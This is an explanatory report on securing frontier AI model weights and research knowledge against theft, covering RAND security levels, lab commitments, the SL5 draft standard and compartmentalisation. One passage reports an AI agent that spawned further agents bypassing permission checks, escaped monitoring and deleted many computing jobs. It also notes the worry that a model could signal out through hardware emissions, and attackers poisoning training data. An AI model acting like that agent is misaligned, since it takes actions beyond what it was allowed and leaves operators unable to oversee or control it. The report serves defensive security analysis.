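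Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told a newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that improving on that would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting what employees can see, all of which could slow model development. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies' spending on security did not match how they talk about risk. She thought they could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

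Anthropic disputed the report's description of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, because outside reviewers may not know about controls that a company keeps secret and may equally miss weaknesses visible only from inside. It is a much weaker objection to the main finding, which Anthropic had already conceded.

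In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that its protections were designed to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers using chains of new zero-days. It added that no frontier developer met that higher standard. Excluding sophisticated insiders affects the rating because SL3 is supposed to cover insiders. A company that stops ordinary criminals but not a skilled employee would rate at about the level that the Financial Times reported. *Closing the AI Security Gap* had also put frontier companies at roughly SL3 earlier in 2026.

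When Anthropic introduced these protections in 2025 as ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), it described them as protecting weights from non-state attackers. Its models have become far more capable since then, but it still promises to stop only that class of attacker.

The August document lists ten controls. Two people must approve access to the weights, computers run only approved programs, and privileged users of cloud systems have to prove their identity again every hour. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave. At 10 megabytes a second, for example, two terabytes of weights would take more than two days to copy out, which would give the company that long to notice. At least two of the controls meet or partly meet SL4, the level above SL3. Allowing only approved programs is an SL4 measure. The data limit partly meets SL4, which calls for enforcing it in hardware, because Anthropic was enforcing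 it in the network in February 2026. Readers can't tell how well the controls work, since Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them and didn't identify which six.

The company also disclosed failures that bear on its ability to notice trouble. One employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and automated monitoring covered none of this activity. People found out when one agent deleted a large number of computing jobs. In another case, a setting disabled the biological weapons filters on traffic from about 50,000 contractors for eleven months and stopped the system from recording what the filters would have caught. Neither incident was a theft, and the monitoring in question is mostly meant to catch misbehaving models. But RAND worries about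 quiet thefts, and a company that learns of a problem because jobs disappear may well miss an intruder who only makes a copy.

Even SL3 gives less protection than it did when RAND defined it. Anthropic investigated criminals it suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. With help from AI, the criminals went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another intrusion, AI agents did nearly all the work and reached data from some 200 of a software provider's customers. Anthropic concluded that the sophistication of an attack no longer shows who is behind it. These victims were not frontier AI companies and may have had much weaker defenses, but the cases support the suspicion that criminals have moved up RAND's scale since 2024 while frontier AI companies' protection has stayed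 at about SL3.

Anthropic expects the problem to get worse. It is adding computing capacity from several providers, some with less mature security than others, and each new site gives attackers another way in. It also thinks AI's abilities are improving faster than defenses.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose third version took effect on February 24, separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans. It recommends that developers be able to protect models even from malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's SL4, as thezvi noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. For its own models, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as rigorous as ASL-3, which does not cover state attackers.

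Anthropic publishes its security goals in a separate document, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. It aims to have central records of all critical AI development by January 1, 2027, with AI searching them for signs of intruders or disloyal staff. By July 1, 2027, it aims to complete a strong majority of its listed improvements to internal systems. Anthropic does not promise to reach any RAND level and says it cannot guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

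Anthropic has made slow progress on the more radical part of the plan. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase of its research into extreme security by four and a half months because it needed the staff for the ordinary improvements. After early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built a prototype of its main research work under isolated conditions and had begun using some of the necessary controls. It had mostly tested how much the restrictions would reduce productivity, and had not focused on providing a corresponding level of physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

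Anthropic thinks it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the target date for its main security goal is July. If the forecast is right, the most valuable models could exist before the company finishes its security improvements, which aren't designed to reach SL5 anyway.

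OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, goes further in one respect by requiring extra safety and security controls, even during development, for models that reach a "Critical" level of danger or that OpenAI expects to reach it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* supports the principle but describes the details as vague or missing. OpenAI might never test some models that it uses only internally, and others could fall just short of the threshold yet be more dangerous than anything on sale.

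Google DeepMind has tied its plans to RAND's scale more explicitly. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended SL2 for models that give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations were for the whole field, and the company said its own adoption might depend on whether other developers did the same. If only one developer accepts the delays of SL4, it may fall behind, which is the competitive problem behind premise 4. All of these commitments are voluntary in the sense that the companies wrote them and can revise them.

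### What is at risk beyond the products on sale

A thief might find stronger models than those on sale. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which it used heavily for programming and generating data but did not plan to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). One of Anthropic's tests measures how often a model finds the root cause of problems that the company's researchers had already solved. thezvi reported that Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest released model at the time. Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. In late November, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubted the companies could release them safely.

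Keeping a model internal protects it from most distillation, because outsiders can't query it. By September Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. However, the public could use Fable 5, which had the same weights as Mythos 5 but broader safeguards. The three agencies say that Moonshot collected a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Holding back Mythos 5 therefore kept outsiders from using the less restricted version, but they could still use some of the same model's capabilities through Fable 5.

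Keeping a model internal does much less to prevent weight theft. The weights are still on the company's servers, and losing them may be more dangerous. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that companies keep versions without safeguards for research, as well as versions trained to be as dangerous as possible to measure the worst case. Some internal models also have access to the systems that train their successors. The essay argues that companies should secure these models first, well enough to stop OC4 attackers, even if the rest of the company takes longer. Starting there would be cheaper than bringing everything up to SL4, since fewer people need access to these models and no customers do.

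AI companies now also hold secrets that their models have discovered. On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency warned that recent unpublished discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. According to Mehta, American officials had revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software that could break certain encryption standards. The agency says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so a state that stole such a method could use it immediately, even if it had no interest in building AI. A limit on outgoing data that delays the theft of a terabyte file by days would not slow the theft of a method that fits in an email.

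## What it takes to keep a model from the most capable states

The most detailed public plan for withstanding a state's top-priority operation is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which the SL5 Task Force published as a draft (version 0.1) in March 2026. Faisal puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. To meet the standard, they would have to change their buildings, chips, networks and staffing.

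### Who wrote the standard, and what it is for

The six authors are Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio, Philip Reiner and a researcher who uses only the name Guy. Reiner heads the Institute for Security and Technology, the nonprofit that houses the task force. About 100 specialists from frontier AI companies, government and data center operators worked on the technical side. The acknowledgments list Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, and senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI, with the caveat that being listed doesn't imply endorsement. People who would have to carry out the plan therefore helped shape it, but their involvement doesn't commit their employers to anything.

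The draft was still version 0.1 at its latest update, on June 4, 2026, according to *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). In July, NIST (2026), the federal agency for technical standards, included a talk by Thiergart about the standard in the program for a workshop on AI data center security.

The task force assumes an attacker at RAND's OC5 level, with about 1,000 people, years of time and up to $1 billion. It wants frontier developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. (In 2025 the target was 2028.) Developers don't have to accept the restrictions yet, but some of the preparations have to start now.

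The design is intended mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. The task force expects such a company to get more value from using its best model for internal research than from sales. That assumption shapes the whole design, because a model used only by employees and other AI systems can stay off the internet.

The standard covers more than RAND's 2024 study did because it addresses sabotage as well as theft. It protects the most capable models, the research and software behind them, the data going in (which an attacker could poison) and the answers coming out (which a rival could use for distillation). But version 0.1 includes only measures that take a long time to prepare, so a company could satisfy all of it and still fall short of SL5. The task force wrote this version as an overlay, a list of additions and changes to NIST's general catalog of security controls,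 and plans to build the complete version on the Defense Department's requirements for classified cloud systems.

### The design, from the outside in

Everything the company does with a protected model, from training to internal use, happens on a network with no connection to the outside world. This network can span several sites, including an office in San Francisco, with encrypted lines between them. Traffic on each line passes through at least two successive encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

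RAND's scores suggest that an air gap alone won't stop this attacker, so the task force put further isolated networks, called Weight Enclaves, inside the air-gapped one. These enclaves hold the weights and the systems that must use them directly to train, run or adjust the model or study its internal workings. Each enclave occupies a single facility.

Only approved code runs in an enclave. Developers have to test it and then sign it cryptographically, which lets a machine check that nobody has altered it since approval. The standard bans interactive coding in the enclave. On the wider network, AI models can write and run experiments without full human review, as long as the experiments stay in confined machines with few privileges. So the most valuable model can plan research from inside the enclave while the experiments run outside it.

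The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, normally without windows. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind an employee. Shielding keeps radio signals from escaping, because a skilled listener can reconstruct information from the faint emissions of computers and power lines. The racks in the enclaves have their own shielding, which must cut a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. The task force also worries that an advanced AI model could vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out.

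The standard is stricter than the intelligence rules in one respect. It requires hardened, alarmed conduits for cables carrying any enclave traffic out of a secure area, while the intelligence rules require them only for unencrypted traffic.

AI chips, or accelerators, have to protect data even from the host computer that normally feeds them data and instructions. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the host may be able to read what the chip is working on. Under the standard, data reaches the accelerator encrypted. The accelerator blocks the host's access to the relevant memory, decrypts the data, does the computation and encrypts the results before restoring that access. It also has to encrypt everything it sends to other accelerators, reject unsigned code, and prove its identity and software to other machines using keys built in at the factory.

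The standard sets five sensitivity levels for staff, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the government's security clearance form, and investigators interview people at the top two levels and their references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only SenL-5 staff can enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorized people have to be present at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of whom must be a SenL-5 custodian. The task force doubts that companies can vet people thoroughly enough without the government's help.

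The remaining checks concern what the company brings in from outside. It has to keep an inventory of suppliers, extend its security requirements to their subcontractors, and inspect important components for tampering, for example with X-rays. Before accepting a delivery of accelerators, it tests a sample to confirm that the security features work. It keeps outside data on physically separate systems until automated screening clears it, and people review what the screening flags.

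### How a limit on outgoing data protects the weights

Model weights fill terabytes, while a model's useful answers are often just text, so the standard limits how much data can leave an enclave each second. Because hardware enforces the limit, it holds even if an attacker has taken over the software undetected.

Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, copying them out takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At one megabit (a million bits) per second, it takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

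| Outgoing limit | Data that can leave in a day | Time to copy two terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 10.8 terabytes | 4.4 hours |
| 80 megabits per second | 864 gigabytes | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 10.8 gigabytes | 185 days |
| 0.25 megabits per second | 2.7 gigabytes | About 2 years |

These figures are illustrative. Under the standard, each company chooses its own numerical limit based on the size of the model and the threat it faces. The standard's appendix lists the right thresholds as an open question.

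A limit of one megabit per second leaves plenty of room for useful work, since it allows 10.8 gigabytes a day, the text of roughly 10,000 long novels. But the 185 days needed to steal the weights at that rate isn't very long for an attacker who can spend years on an operation. For the limit alone to provide two years of protection, the company would have to set it at about a quarter of a megabit per second. A thief who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, as developers often do to make models cheaper to run, would need only a quarter of the time.

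Other parts of the design make this harder. Compressing the weights requires a program, and the enclave runs only signed programs. The calculation also assumes that the thief can use the whole connection, but the stolen data would have to share it with legitimate traffic, which the company monitors. A thief who got the weights out of the enclave would still have to get them out of the wider network, which is also isolated.

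The limit does not protect small secrets such as research ideas, which need other safeguards. The model's answers are also small. If a transcript is 50 kilobytes, the roughly 10,000 transcripts that Anthropic counts as a successful distillation attack would leave the enclave in a little over an hour at one megabit per second. This is one reason to keep the answers on the isolated network too. The task force also notes that companies will need different controls if the outputs they must move are not much smaller than the model.

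To stay within the limit, a company can remove the model's written reasoning from its answers before sending them out, or combine many results into one. It can also send out only a general plan for an experiment and have weaker models on the wider network work out the details. Anything too large for the connection has to travel on encrypted drives. These bypass the limit, so their safety depends on the encryption and the people carrying them.

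### What it costs to work this way

Researchers on the isolated network and the AI agents that work for them can't search the web or download software packages. They have to wait for anything new to pass through screening. If a training run in the enclave fails because of a bug, nobody can try a fix on the spot, because the corrected code has to be tested and signed first. Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls are banned in the secure areas, which makes it harder to work with colleagues elsewhere.

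Large training runs may be the most difficult to carry out. Companies can spread training over several data centers, but the chips at those sites must keep exchanging updates to the model. In an enclave, those updates would soon exceed the limit on outgoing data, so a company would have to train the model at one site or carry the updates between sites on drives. As an example, the task force describes a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, with physical deliveries once a day to synchronize the sites. It calls this speculative and concedes that training across sites may prove infeasible. If it does, companies would face more pressure to build one enormous site, which is also easier to sabotage than several smaller ones.

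The standard contains no estimate of the total slowdown. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart said that the extreme compartmentalization typical of American secret programs would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies, and that leading engineers did not want to move to data centers in the desert. The design reflects both concerns by letting staff work from a secure office in a city and applying the strictest rules only in the enclaves, so most experiments can run outside them. Researchers would still lose a good deal of the speed and informality they are used to.

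### Isolation and paying customers

A company can't run an ordinary public service from the protected copy of a model. The public can't reach any part of the isolated network, and a connection for customers would also give attackers a way in. In 2025, Thiergart asked whether anyone would be able to run models at all under SL5. The standard allows employees and other AI systems inside the network to use them.

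Keeping a second copy on ordinary servers for customers would defeat much of the purpose of isolating a model, since a thief could take that copy instead. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had the same weights, for instance, so isolating the Mythos copy would have achieved little while Fable was on sale. SL5 therefore makes most sense for a model that a company doesn't sell. The company could keep its strongest model in the enclave and sell weaker ones outside it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that frontier companies jointly commit to a milder version of this.

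Isolating the strongest model becomes expensive when it is also the one customers most want. The task force expects research to matter more than sales. That may prove right for a company whose AI does most of its research, but the company still has to pay for its chips in the meantime. If competitors sell models of similar strength, a company that isolates its own gives up revenue as well as speed.

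It is easier to protect a finished model that serves a few selected users. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 sites that run trained models but do not train new ones. They would use data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, and components mathematically proven to behave as specified. In 2024 RAND's view was that SL5 was not yet possible. It now says that such sites "can be implemented today using proven technologies", but this claim is about a restricted design that still needs testing. The sites have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also calls for detailed design work and prototypes.

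Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposed that the government first fund small pilot sites that run models, and build full-scale sites later. The pilots could also serve as emergency shelters for a model that turned out to be critical only after its training. However, a shelter protects the weights only from the day they arrive. If the company trained the model at an SL3 site, a capable state may already have a copy.

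### Why some parts have to start years ahead

A company can introduce code signing, tighter access rules and traffic monitoring fairly quickly. Chips, buildings and a vetted workforce take longer, so it can only keep the promise of switching on SL5 within six months if they are ready beforehand.

Chips are the clearest example of why security has to be planned early. A manufacturer has to include hardware security features before tapeout, when the final design goes to the factory, because a software update can't add circuits later. Buyers who want these features therefore have to negotiate while the manufacturer is still planning the chip, or wait for a later generation. The task force says hardware security features take years to develop.

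Buildings are hard to secure after they are built because shielding and clean power supplies are part of the structure, and the need for several layers of barriers around the secure area affects the choice of site. Adding these features to a working data center would mean rebuilding around equipment that the company wants to keep running. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the AI policy institute IAPS, argues that including security from the outset is simpler and cheaper, and that some measures are possible only then. Operators are building AI data centers at an unprecedented rate, and any site they complete without these features may never reach SL5.

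The company also needs enough screened people to run the sites with staff working in pairs, and an insider threat team with legal, personnel and security expertise. If it began screening only after deciding to activate SL5, it could have a finished building that very few employees were allowed to enter.

Even the planned schedule may be too slow. The standard cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028, the first year the task force hopes SL5 will be available. On the default path, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, SL5 will probably come after AI can automate AI research. In that case, companies would develop the models that most need SL5 before it is available. They could wait for it, but the competitive pressure that discourages them from investing in security would also discourage waiting.

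Official standards are further behind. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats data centers for frontier training as a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value, and examines where existing standards fall short. The federal government's AI Action Plan calls for new standards for high-security AI data centers. NIST's first draft on the subject, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site, building, power and cooling systems, supply chain and staff to later work, although several of these take the longest to prepare.

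### What nobody can buy yet

Much of the design uses things that already exist. Companies can buy certified encryption devices and shielded racks, and builders know how to construct rooms for secret intelligence. But the draft standard describes four requirements that commercial products did not fully meet in early 2026:

| Requirement | What was available |
|---|---|
| The accelerator itself keeps the host computer out of its memory | On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, this depended on a protected area in the host's processor |
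| The accelerator resists physical attack wherever it holds unencrypted data | Commercial protections did not cover physical attacks |
| The accelerator blocks series of approved operations that together leak data | Commercial products had no mechanism for this |
| Screening reliably detects hostile data | The best methods did not stop sophisticated attackers |

The third requirement is necessary because, even if every program is signed, a compromised host could run several approved operations in an unintended order to extract data that none of them would release alone. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, has the chip's built-in software check the whole sequence of tasks. Alternatively, a company can combine many operations into a few large ones and verify that none of them leaks data, alone or in combination. This doesn't require the manufacturer's cooperation, but it is more work for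 the company. The task force doesn't know whether either method is practical for ordinary training and research.

Newer hardware has closed part of the gap. According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 is the first system to protect data across an entire rack, and it encrypts every link among 72 AI chips and 36 host processors. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that its protections preserve up to 98 percent of normal performance, so speed may not be a major obstacle. But NVIDIA describes a single security domain that includes the host processors, whereas the standard calls for AI chips that are secure even if the host is not. Encryption within a rack also does not address physical attacks on the chips.

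Buyers have trouble checking such protections themselves. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) uses scattered and incomplete documents to reconstruct how an earlier version worked. The researchers could experiment on the one component whose code was public, but had to speculate about some of the others. They found security problems and reported them to NVIDIA. A company facing an OC5 attacker would want much better evidence, especially because a state may be able to obtain the missing documents.

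Specialists outside the task force also see hardware as a priority. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields to rank the most important work in AI security. Confidential computing, which includes the chip protections described here, came fourth. A tamper-proof module for holding weights came eighth. It has yet to be developed, two years after RAND listed a similar device among what was still missing for SL5.

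Encryption devices exist for the links between distant sites, but the task force isn't sure that even several in a row can secure a long-distance connection against a capable state. If they can't, companies would have to carry data between sites on drives, and the secure office in San Francisco might not be feasible, since it needs a line to the data center.

Hostile data may be the hardest of these problems, because more money and better construction won't necessarily solve it. A frontier model learns from enormous amounts of material written by strangers, and an attacker can hide examples in it that make the model misbehave later. The attacker doesn't need a network connection to reach the model, since the isolated network still has to take in data. The standard requires screening and quarantine, but people see only what the automatic screening flags, and may review just a sample if it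 flags too much, so a well-disguised attack would get through. The task force acknowledges that fully addressing this threat will take research breakthroughs, and that these may not come. MATS, a research training program, reports that the SL5 team is now building mock data centers with frontier companies. These may show whether the walls, networks and procedures work together, but they can't provide a reliable test for poisoned data.

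## Keeping research knowledge secret

The limit on outgoing data that protects weights does little for research knowledge, which takes up far less space. At one megabit per second, two terabytes of weights would take 185 days to leave an enclave, but a page of text (about 3 kilobytes) would take a fortieth of a second, and a training system with 50,000 lines of code would take about 16 seconds. An employee can also memorize an idea and walk out with it, which no network control prevents.

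A company could therefore protect its weights from every state and still fail to keep secret the knowledge it needs to build its next model. RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights is about how to prevent this.

### What counts as an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count both an idea and the code that implements it as insights. They exclude weights, raw data and chips, as well as public knowledge that a company hasn't built into something proprietary. They also recorded experts' remarks on the importance of knowing what doesn't work, which can spare a rival many failed experiments.

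How hard an insight is to protect depends on its complexity, how many employees need it, where the company keeps it, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. Rivals could see the concept of a reasoning model once one was on sale, while a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. Valuable insights don't seem to be any easier to protect. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, is a compact idea, and workshop participants said an insight like this could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

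### What two years of insights would save a rival

From 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved every eight months, so training efficiency grew by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also give a rate of about threefold a year, citing a November 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and others. That paper is about the falling cost of running models, so it only roughly supports the figure for training.

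If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, a rival whose methods were two years behind would need only an eighth as much compute after stealing all the missing ones. A training run that would have cost $1 billion in compute would cost about $125 million. If the compute needed falls threefold a year instead, the rival would need a ninth as much. Developers have been increasing the compute for frontier training runs about fivefold a year, and at that pace an eightfold increase takes more than 15 months. The stolen methods would be especially useful to a country that can't get enough advanced chips.

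Most thieves would gain less than this calculation suggests, because it assumes that the rival knew none of the two years' advances. Developers publish some advances, and competitors work out others. A rival only one year behind would reduce its needs by a factor of 2.8. The advantage also lasts only until the rival would have found the methods anyway.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek as an example. Public reports suggest that its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks using roughly a tenth of the training compute. But the researchers credit this partly to distillation, so the case doesn't show how much ideas alone contributed.

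### Why careless talk is open to every attacker

Twenty experts contributed to the study, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing. The team also conducted eight longer interviews. The experts judged which attackers could use each method and how well the proposed defenses would work. The team then compared the two sets of judgments to find levels that were too weak or too strong.

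The resulting list has 44 attack methods. RAND's weights study supplied 38 of them, and these six are new:

- drawing out information in conversation
- learning from former employees
- watching or listening from outside a building
- planting cameras or microphones inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks insights

In the 2024 weights study, bribery scored 1 out of 5 for the two weakest classes of attacker. For insights, however, the experts rated human contacts and weak internal procedures as highly feasible routes for every class, including amateurs. This is probably because getting an idea takes much less work. An attacker may only have to ask a good question at a conference dinner, whereas getting the weights requires persuading an employee to knowingly break the rules and copy a monitored file.

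Intelligence officers use the term "elicitation" for steering an innocent-seeming conversation so that the other person reveals something without noticing. AI researchers are easy targets because their profession values open discussion, and they may not know which details their employer considers secret. People who have changed jobs may not realize that what they know is proprietary. The attacker needs patience and enough technical knowledge to follow the answer, but not a state's budget. Exploiting exposed passwords and badly configured systems was also rated as feasible for everyone, because it too relies on the defender's mistakes.

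The size of the differences between methods is unclear because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about compartmentalization. A feasible method also doesn't always produce much. For example, an amateur might overhear only one trick, which is a smaller problem than an intelligence service collecting hundreds.

States can also plant listening devices. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved Great Seal with a listening device inside, which American intelligence did not find until 1952. In 2004, Australian agents posing as aid workers planted microphones in East Timor's cabinet room during negotiations over oil. Such devices could pick up a research meeting, though they would be of little use for stealing weights.

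A company's own AI tools may also leak research secrets. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase can reveal one team's methods to an employee on another team who isn't permitted to see them. To prevent this, the company would have to restrict what the assistant can read for each team, which makes it less useful.

### The five levels, and how compartments work

The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, build on the security levels for weights. To protect its insights, a company also has to protect its weights, because they can reveal some of the methods used to make them. It can still choose different levels for the two, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights.

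| Level | Attackers | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Private AI systems for internal testing, intrusion detection, confidentiality agreements that cover insights |
| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Encrypted and centrally managed devices, security training, exit procedures, sharing only with teams that need the research |
| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal compartments with codewords, sensitivity labels, screening of new hires, monitoring for unusual behavior, no personal devices |
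| ISL4 | Routine state operations | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, isolated production networks, two-person access, soundproof and shielded rooms, travel rules, review of publications |
| ISL5 | States' top priorities | Physically separate sites, staff confined to one compartment, cleared personnel, separate suppliers, no remote work |

The main difference between protecting research knowledge and protecting weights is compartmentalization. A company can lock weights in a few places, but it has to let many people use its insights, so it divides the insights up and limits who knows each part. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of compute. Dr. Chen, a researcher on the company's data team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data.

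Without compartments, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to a laptop. At ISL2, Chen's manager asks the training team's leader, who sends a summary. At ISL3, someone cleared for the recipe writes a version that leaves out the techniques. The monitoring system logs it and raises an alert because it is the first transfer between the two compartments.

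At ISL4, two people have to approve the request, and the company marks Chen's copy so it can trace a leak. An intruder who controlled every server in Chen's compartment still couldn't decrypt the recipe. At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. The request goes through administrators who aren't allowed to see technical content, and the answer arrives on a drive while two people supervise.

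Chen gets an answer every time, but the answer takes longer and contains less information. The example involves only one question. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Researchers also may not know beforehand which detail will matter, and each follow-up question would have to go through the same process.

Compartments limit losses better than they prevent them. Suppose a company has five compartments, and a state has an 80 percent chance of recruiting a source in each. If the chances are independent, the state will almost certainly get into at least one compartment, but it has only a 33 percent chance of getting into all five. Compartments would therefore seriously hinder a state that needs the complete method, but barely hinder one that would be satisfied with a single good idea.

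### What researchers would give up at ISL4 and ISL5

ISL1 and ISL2 cost little, and ISL3 resembles what defense contractors and other security-conscious companies already do. The top two levels would change how researchers live as well as how they work.

At ISL4, staff with access to insights need approval for international travel. The company reviews their papers, blog posts and social media profiles when these touch on sensitive work. Those with access to the most sensitive insights must disclose relationships that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to coercion. A security team compares building-entry records, travel and the content of communications to spot unusual behavior. Remote work is allowed only from a few approved offices.

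At ISL5, staff may discuss protected insights only in approved secure areas, not at home or over dinner with colleagues. The company may forbid some staff to travel to certain events or countries, and may require them to live on or next to the site. Only people cleared under a single country's system have access, and insights aren't routinely shared with foreign nationals. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate how many researchers this would exclude, but AI companies recruit worldwide, and some of those excluded might join a rival.

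These restrictions are broader than those in the SL5 design for weights, which applies its strictest rules only inside the enclaves. A company can't confine insights to an enclave, because researchers carry them in their heads.

Publishing less harms the whole field. The RAND study's examples of insights come from published research, and include the transformer and the discovery that performance improves predictably with more compute and data. The list couldn't include secret methods, but it shows how much today's developers have relied on one another's papers. One company can stop publishing and still read what others publish, but if all the leading companies stop, each has to make more of the discoveries itself.

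### When the finding itself is dangerous

The cryptographic discoveries behind the NSA's warning of December 2, 2026 don't meet RAND's definition of an insight, because they don't improve AI systems. But they are just as hard to keep secret, and a thief could use them without AI chips or engineers.

In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said that the discoveries did not pose an immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies didn't say which systems were affected.

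Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. In recent months, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying existing cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies therefore want everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and is meant to withstand quantum computers. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

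The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also tightened security around their most capable models. That makes sense because someone who stole the right model's weights might be able to use it to find the weaknesses again, even without the notes.

The purpose of secrecy here is to give people time to replace the vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027. Under an executive order from June 2026, federal agencies have until 2030 to protect the exchange of encryption keys in their most important systems, until 2031 for digital signatures, and until 2035 to complete the transition.

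The secret may not last that long. The companies didn't make clear whether they had found the same weaknesses, but if two of them made such discoveries within months of each other, a third could too. They acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs". The warning also helps other researchers, who can learn from it that there are weaknesses to find in cryptography now in use, and that the new standards are the wrong place to look.

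Keeping the details secret also makes things harder for defenders. Soghoian argued in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the lack of solid information was causing panic, and that panic is an expensive way to carry out major upgrades. He wanted the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk. He also thought that telling AI companies to stop cryptographic research was unwise and wouldn't work. Sources disagree on whether officials have tried to do that. VandeHei described such an effort in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), but Barrett reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs* (2026) that the NSA denied slowing AI.

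### Whether secrecy slows the defender more than the thief

People often object that strict secrecy holds back a company's own researchers while rivals soon rediscover the same ideas. RAND's experts disagreed about two matters relevant to whether secrecy holds researchers back.

Experts disagreed about physical protections such as soundproofing, shielding and isolated facilities. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against states. The intelligence specialists have probably seen more attacks of this kind, but they also come from organizations where such measures are routine.

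The other was lost productivity. Experts on both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and that it would greatly reduce productivity, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the disruption. Nobody measured how much strict secrecy would slow the work. Only one of the 20 participants was listed as an expert in AI research, so the study is better evidence about attacks than about what researchers would lose.

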